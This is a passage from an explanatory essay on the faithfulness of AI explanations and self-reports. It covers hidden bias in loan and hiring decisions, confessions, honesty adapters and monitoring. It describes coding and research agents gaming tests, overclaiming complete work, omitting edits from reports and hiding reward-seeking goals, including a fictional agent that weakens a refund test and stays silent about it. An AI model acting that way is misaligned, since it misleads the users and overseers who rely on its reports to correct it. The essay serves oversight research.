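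Some unverbalized factors can be legitimate. QwQ-32B favored applicants who spoke Spanish for a software job that didn't require it, and an employer might reasonably value a second language. But in a small follow-up on four other models, Spanish usually had a larger effect than French or German, which suggests that ethnicity may play a part. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to whoever uses the search to judge whether a factor is proper. The search can also find only the factors that the proposing model suggests.

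### Omissions in hiring and medicine

The hiring results partly repeat earlier findings by Karvonen and Marks (2025), who chose the factors by hand in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they told models not to discriminate and gave them simple hiring tasks, race and gender made almost no difference. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

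Researchers found 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision flipped when only the signal of race or gender changed. Its reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of these cases.

Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with college affiliations. Models favored candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The preference could have reflected prestige or another difference between the colleges. To find out, they used a separate set of examples to locate the patterns in open models' internal activity that distinguish Black from White people, then neutralized those patterns. Most of the preference disappeared, so the college probably acted as a proxy for race. An overseer with access to a model's internals could therefore test a suspected proxy even if the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

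In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a way to score how well a model's explanations match what influenced its answers. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

| | Original | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, aged 54 | Man, chosen 26% of the time | Woman, chosen 70% of the time |
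| Candidate B, aged 26 | Woman, chosen 74% of the time | Man, chosen 30% of the time |
| Explanations that cite traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cite age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cite gender | 0% | 0% |

The model preferred the woman both times. After the swap, one of its explanations cited the older candidate's greater life and work experience, although her age had not changed.

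The score compares two numbers for each factor in a question:

$$\mathcal F(x)=\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{CE},\ \text{EE}\big)$$

The causal effect (CE) is how much the model's answers shift when the factor changes. EE is how often its explanations mention the factor as an influence. A score of 1 means explanations mention factors in proportion to their effect.

On 30 ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, though the ranking is uncertain with so few questions. The scores can also mislead, because GPT-3.5 scored highest but hid social bias more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o more often hid the apparent influence of its safety training. When one question described a rich man and a poor man and asked which was incompetent, GPT-4o nearly always answered that the situation was too ambiguous to tell. When the researchers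 removed only the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often picked one of them.

Models also omit factors that nobody would want to hide. In a question about a 19-year-old patient, her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect. Neither hiding disallowed factors nor trying to give the patient useful advice can fully explain such omissions.

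### What newer models leave out

The paired loan test may give different results on models released since then. Some studies from 2026 test related behavior on newer models, most of which have downloadable weights.

A common method is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question and see whether the model follows it without saying so. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that leading reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, often did this. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, repeated the test on two small models. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned it about 22 percent of the time and Gemma-4-12B did so 12 percent of the time, after a correction for answers that changed by chance. When the models were told to ignore the user's opinion but the hint still changed the answer, Qwen mentioned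 it only 2 percent of the time and Gemma never did.

Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision instead of the explanation. Their method deletes from the question everything that the model's reasoning didn't cite, then asks again in a new session. On questions with hints, this raised the correlation between factors' effects on the answer and their mentions in the reasoning from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. A lender using this method would remove the sentence about religion before the second decision, unless the first round of reasoning had cited it. But a proxy for religion that the model cited, such as the applicant's college, would stay in. The lender would also have to keep the first decision for an overseer to learn that religion had affected it.

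How a model receives information also affects whether its reasoning mentions it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with material that revealed the user's views. Among the answers that matched those views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them.

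Every model recorded this less often when the material came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the views from raw emails or notes than when it had a summary. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning had different effects on different models and did not reliably close the gap between tool and message.

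In lending, an applicant's ethnicity or religion is more likely to reach a model this way than to be stated outright. For example, a bank statement might show donations to a mosque. If the pattern holds for loan decisions, tests that state the factor outright would underestimate how often models fail to mention it in practice.

Stated reasons are still useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions, and found that it did for every model tested. Luo and colleagues used the same measure on questions where a hint had changed the answer, and found that Gemma's explanations made the predictions worse. These results are compatible because explanations can be informative on average but still mislead when an unmentioned factor decided the outcome, and those are the cases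 an overseer most needs to find.

### Asking a model what would change its mind

A lender could also get recourse advice from the language model by asking what would have led it to approve the application. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on such questions. The models used a person's age and education, for example, to predict whether they earned over $50,000, or a house's size and number of rooms to predict whether it cost over $1.5 million. Each model then had to alter the description so that its own prediction would change.

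The datasets were small enough for the researchers to collect a model's prediction for every possible input. They could therefore check whether the altered description really changed the prediction, and how much further it went than necessary:

$$\text{excess distance}=d(z,z')-d(z,z_M)$$

Here *z* is the original description, *z′* is the model's suggestion and *z*<sub>M</sub> is the nearest description that would have changed the prediction. The distance *d* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full span of the dataset.

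OpenAI's o3 always suggested a change that worked, but its changes were larger than needed by an average of 16 percent of the span on the income task, 42 percent on house prices and 50 percent on heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it answered 46 percent of the time with the largest house in the dataset, which had four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

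When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, most suggestions failed. On the income task, the average share that worked fell from 97 percent to 36 percent. Across all tasks and models, only 15 percent of the suggestions were the smallest possible change.

Both errors make bad recourse advice. The fictional applicant needed 8 more points and could get them by paying down a card. A model that overshoots might tell them to clear every debt, double their income and wait ten years, which would work but isn't useful. A model that undershoots might tell them to pay off a little of the card balance, and they would be refused again. A lender can easily catch undershooting by running the altered application through the model in a new session before sending the advice. It can catch overshooting only by searching for smaller changes that would still work, as the recourse methods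 for ordinary credit models do.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often suggest edits that do change their decisions. It also reports that when the prompt guided models with a rationale, their explanations looked better to a human reader, because the edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people would point to. But these edits changed the decision less often, so the explanations were less accurate about the model.

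### Does writing for the applicant cause the omissions?

In the loan and hiring experiments, the models wrote their reasoning while making a decision. Nobody asked them to advise the applicant or to mention only things the applicant could change. So models leave out influential factors even when recourse isn't the aim, but these experiments can't show whether aiming at recourse makes the omissions more common. To find out, researchers would need to take decisions that a known factor had flipped, ask the same model to explain them once to the applicant and once to an auditor, and compare how often it cited the factor.

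*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) is the closest available test. It had 20 models explain denials based on written rules, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both far more recent than the models in the loan test. In one case, US public housing rules barred a family for two separate reasons: its assets were over the limit and it owned a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family spent them down and reapplied, it would still be turned away because of the home.

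Arunkumar V counts an explanation as valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the denial. When several rules each block the request independently, a valid explanation has to cite at least one fact from each rule. The five most advanced models gave valid explanations in 92 to 99 percent of cases with more than one reason for denial, but averaged 84 percent in cases with four or more.

The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, while another asked for an explanation of any length to the person who had made the request. Most of the smaller models did better with the second prompt, mainly because they wrote more. Arunkumar V also asked three models to address the person within the original length limit, and the share of valid explanations rose or fell by no more than 4 percentage points. Asking these models to say what the person should change also made little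 difference.

On this evidence, an explanation's length matters more than its audience. But the models were explaining rules they could read in the prompt, whereas an unverbalized factor is part of the model's own decision and isn't written down. The models also had no disallowed factor to mention or omit.

The most effective instruction was to name every rule that caused the denial. It raised the share of valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. A lender can give that instruction only if it has a list of rules for the model to check, and no such list exists when a language model makes the decision itself.

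Checking whether the stated reasons are true would not have caught the omissions. Arunkumar V had three language models grade a sample of the explanations, and they gave 84 to 89 percent of them one of the top two marks for correctness. Those marks barely distinguished explanations that would help the person from ones that would leave them denied again. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best grader separated the two almost perfectly, but it had the rules used to make the decision. To check this for a language model's decision, an overseer would have to change the application and run the model again.

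## What follows for AI systems that report on themselves?

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a file editor or a command line. An agent may take hundreds of actions and then sum them up in a closing message, which is often all the user reads. That message is a *self-report*, an AI system's own account of what it did and why. Like a denial letter, it picks a few facts out of many, so the lesson from credit may carry over:

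1. A report meant to help a user act selects facts that the user can act on.
2. Overseers sometimes need facts outside that selection.
3. An overseer who has only the report can't tell whether it leaves out such a fact.
4. Overseers should therefore not treat reports written for users as evidence that a system behaved well.

A report can still give an overseer a lead, as the word "postcode" does in a denial letter, but the overseer can't conclude from it that there is nothing else to find.

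For AI agents, premise 1 is the doubtful one. Recourse methods leave out immutable features because their search rules don't allow those features to change. A language model has no such rule, so it could tell the user everything.

### A fictional deployment

Suppose a developer can't deploy a new version of an online shop and asks a coding agent for help. The new version must first pass automated tests, one of which checks that the shop refuses to refund the same order twice. The agent finds that this test fails. Instead of fixing the refund code, it edits the test to check only that the refund page loads. The deployment still fails because the server has no database password, which only the developer can supply. In its closing message, the agent tells the developer that the password is missing and where to enter it.

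Everything in the message is true and the advice works. The shop goes live, and customers can collect the same refund twice.

Like a letter that mentions only card utilization, the message gives complete advice but leaves out important parts of what happened. An overseer with the project's version history can see the edited test whatever the message contains, just as one with the points table can see the postcode.

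But a loan applicant can do little about a postcode, while the developer could restore the test in a minute. The message could omit the test because the developer had asked only to get the shop online, which didn't require restoring it. This omission is harder to defend than the lender's, since the developer, whom the message was supposed to help, would have wanted to know.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 percent of them, the agent had misreported the state of its work, typically by claiming success too early. This share grew over the period to April 2026, although such episodes became rarer overall. The method finds only problems that a developer noticed, so the weakened test would not have counted.

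Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided that problem by comparing agents' reports with complete records of their actions. They planted defects in collections of documents or code and had twelve models review the collections. Each model could read all the files at once. A file counted as opened if the agent saw at least one line found only in that file.

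| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

About four-fifths of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The agents that reported skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was partial.

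Models misled users in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it falsely claimed a complete review 59 percent of the time and otherwise admitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only about 10 percent of its incomplete reviews, but it left the gap unmentioned in 66 percent. Grok therefore misled users more often, yet an overseer who checked only for false statements would have judged it much more honest than Claude.

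The prompts had asked the agents to report how they scoped their reviews, so a focus on useful advice does not explain these omissions. The results therefore do little to support premise 1, but they strengthen the conclusion. Readers of recourse advice at least know what kind of feature it will leave out, but an agent's omissions follow no published rule, so an overseer can't work out where to look for them.

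### Where the comparison with credit breaks down

The lender, not its scorecard, writes the letters explaining refusals, and an examiner can check how it chose the reasons. With an agent, the model that weakened a test also writes the report, so one fault can affect both. A model that has learned to treat passing tests as the goal may edit a test to make it pass, then leave the edit out of its report because it considers it a detail. This makes self-reports less trustworthy than letters. But an agent usually still has the record of its edits in its context when it writes the report, whereas staff at the student lender Earnest allegedly had to guess why a model had refused someone.

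Training adds a problem that credit letters don't have. Developers train language models partly by rewarding outputs that people or automated graders rate highly. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a report admitting to unfinished work may get a lower rating than one claiming everything is done, so training could teach models to hide gaps. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

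*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards affect honesty. It compared an early and a late stage of one model's training, and varied what the model believed its grader would reward. The early version behaved much the same whatever it believed, but the late version's willingness to lie depended far more on those beliefs, both on a coding task that involved keeping promises and on one where the model could succeed only by reporting falsified numbers. A model like this might report honestly in a test because it infers that honesty is being graded, and less honestly elsewhere. This difference from credit strengthens the case against relying on reports written for users more than any other.

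An agent can also answer follow-up questions, which weakens the analogy. A denial letter is fixed once the lender sends it, but the developer could ask the agent, "Did you change any tests?" Anthropic describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro made an unauthorized change to a research project and disclosed it only when asked directly. Questions can therefore uncover facts that a report omits, but a developer who has been told only about a missing password has no reason to ask about tests.

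The analogy to credit also weakens when the user and the overseer are the same person. An applicant and a regulator have different roles, and a lender may have trade secrets to keep from the applicant. A developer working alone is the only person checking the agent, and nobody benefits from hiding the weakened test from them. The agent can list what it changed in a line of the same message, so that developer doesn't need a separate channel. In a large company, the developer may only want to ship the new version while a security team needs to know about the test, which is much closer to the situation in credit.

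Users already do much of this oversight. In 91 percent of the episodes whose resolution Tang and colleagues could see, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, while in 3 percent it corrected itself unprompted. Oversight by users works less well when they give agents longer tasks and watch them less closely.

### Research reports that overstate the results

An agent's report can mislead even when it is written only to let someone judge the work. The research group Epoch AI gave two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new method for training language models. The goal was to match a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for training time, and that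 Fable's gave no real improvement.

Both agents reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will then beat the method's true average by about 1.5 points, and a report that gives only that run will show a gain that doesn't exist. Both agents recognized this in their working records. Fable described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

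The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little or drew on earlier work. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left these facts out. The fictional deployment message failed in the same way, but the readers here wanted an evaluation, so the omission can't be explained by readers having no use for the facts. Epoch's researchers discovered the problem by checking the work themselves, which uses up much of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

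Reports are harder to check when their numbers are real but describe something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied 135 papers that nine agents had written on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the papers for integrity. The researchers checked 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. An automated check that only searches the files for each number would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these.

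Their own tool checks whether the text around a number points to the right result. People judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the others were traceable too. An overseer can therefore put considerable trust in a number that passes, but a failure only means that a person should check the number.

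### Rewarding a second report for honesty

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that records of an agent's actions establish what happened but not necessarily what the agent judged to be true when it reported. Version history shows that the agent edited the refund test, but the agent may have thought the test was out of date, which would make the edit an honest mistake. An overseer might learn what the agent thought from a second report written for oversight, much as under EU law an authority can receive material that a customer doesn't see.

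OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of this idea, tested on GPT-5 Thinking. A *confession* is a second output, separate from the answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user's request.
2. A system message asks it for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met. It assesses whether the answer met each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
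4. In training, the answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness.
5. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

Because of the last step, a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for admitting it. But if an admission reduced the answer's reward, training would teach the model not to admit cheating.

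In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, which made the letter look correct to a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect training to favor honest confessions. Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Training will favor the trick. Lying about the trick in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to what it did. If the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time, the model gets more reward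 for confessing honestly.

That argument is stronger against elaborate lies than against omissions. It is easy to write a confession that marks every goal as met. To catch a false one, the confession's grader would have to find the fault in the answer, which the answer's own grader may have failed to do. The model also has to know about a fault before it can admit it.

OpenAI tested the method by training a model on tasks like the word-count letter, using the same unreliable grader for the answers and the confessions. The model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that a confession can stay honest while the answer gets worse, at least for a fault as obvious as a wrong word count.

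In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, so how often the model confessed after misbehaving depends on how often it misbehaved. The figure would be the same if the model misbehaved in 44 percent of cases and confessed nine times out of ten, or misbehaved in 8.8 percent and confessed half the time.

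OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that a somewhat better version of the training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When the model had behaved badly, it became more likely to name a specific goal it had failed to meet, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Some of this improvement may reflect more thorough confessions rather than more honest ones.

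Confessions got worse on one test, which measured whether models deliberately give wrong answers to avoid a consequence of scoring well. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted that its answers were wrong but did not explicitly say why. An overseer would want to know why, because a deliberate wrong answer calls for a different response than a mistake does.

In the fictional deployment, a confession would reveal the weakened test if the model listed "keep the tests as strict as they were" among its implied instructions. If it listed only "find out why the deployment fails", it could truthfully report full compliance. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to the questions people ask but "not to questions we did not know to ask for." A regulator requesting a targeted summary has the same problem, since it also has to know what to ask for.

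None of these studies had one model describe the same work once for a user and once for an overseer. OpenAI's comes closest, since its model admitted some things in confessions that it had hidden in its answers. But a confession also has its own format, instructions and reward, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the change of reader.

### Training models to disclose their own faults

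Other researchers have trained models to disclose faults that they would otherwise deny. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether it had been correct. The effect carried over to hidden goals, which are much more serious than factual errors. When the researchers gave each model a hidden goal and questioned it later, the original model always denied having one, while the retrained model nearly always admitted it and rarely confessed to a goal it didn't have.

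This shows that a model can learn candor from simple examples, but the hidden goals were in the model's written instructions, so it only had to disclose what it could read. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in a follow-up that the training, which deliberately included wrong answers, also led the model to make more factual mistakes on questions similar to those it was trained on.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) kept honesty training from affecting the model's answers by confining it to an *adapter*. This is a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers and is switched on afterwards to review the answer. They tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up quirks in a grading system and to deny doing so. For example, the grading system preferred answers that gave countries' populations, even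 where these were irrelevant.

| Reviewer | Answers with a quirk that it flagged | Normal answers that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model, with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

An ordinary Llama reading the same answers had no way of knowing about the quirks, so it caught fewer than half. The model with the adapter caught nearly all of them and sometimes named the quirk, which suggests it drew on knowledge an outside reader doesn't have. A second report can therefore supply facts that are hard to get any other way. But the researchers tried to keep only training examples in which the model was aware of its fault, because the others would have taught it to guess.

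In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to describe their general habits instead of reviewing one answer. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known habit, and then trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own habit. An overseer can attach this adapter to a new copy and ask that copy what is unusual about it.

The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models that others had trained to hide a troubling habit. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

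One of the hidden habits was close to the fictional case. When a programming problem was impossible, the model wrote code that only returned the expected test answers, then presented it as a complete solution. It never admitted this when asked directly. In a smaller experiment on this habit and one other, a simpler version of the adapter got the models to describe the habit in about a quarter of their responses.

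Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapter on the Llama model with the grading quirks. With the adapter, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 quirks, up from 2, but it never disclosed the goal behind them, which was to score well with the grading system. In Dietz and colleagues' reviews of individual answers, the model did sometimes cite what the grading system favored. Other differences between the two methods could explain this, but it suggests that overseers may learn more by asking a model about a particular action than by asking it to describe itself.

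### What a second report cannot contain

Even an honest model can't report an influence it hasn't detected. Studies of models' self-knowledge have had mixed results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained in one study to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another study, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states accurately, but warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion.

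People have the same limitation. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments from 1977 in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes.

Unverbalized factors, such as religion in the loan tests, are especially hard to report. A model reviewing one application has no second version to compare it with, and its decision may look reasonable. To report that religion mattered, the model would have to predict correctly what it would have decided about a version it has never seen. A confession that checks the decision against each of the lender's instructions might also miss the problem, since a refusal for high debt can comply with all of them.

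Barak and colleagues have some evidence of this weakness. They gave a monitoring system either a model's confession or its step-by-step reasoning, and tested whether the monitor could detect the influence of a hint or a bias. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession. This did not surprise them, because they had designed confessions to report wrongdoing rather than influences. In some cases confessions helped, so an overseer should use both when they are available.

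Overseers still need outside tests to detect such influences. An overseer can give the coding agent the same broken deployment many times, change one detail of the request, and compare what the agent does to the code's tests. This works even if the agent's reports are unreliable, because the records of its edits show what it did. Self-reports can still help the overseer choose which details to vary. For example, if a confession lists time pressure among its difficult judgments, the overseer has a good reason to vary the deadline.

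Suppose the agent weakens the refund test in 3 of 100 runs when the request mentions no deadline, and in 15 of 100 when the developer needs the shop online within the hour. The agent could honestly report all 18 edits, and an overseer reading the reports one at a time would still not learn that the deadline had made the edits five times as common.
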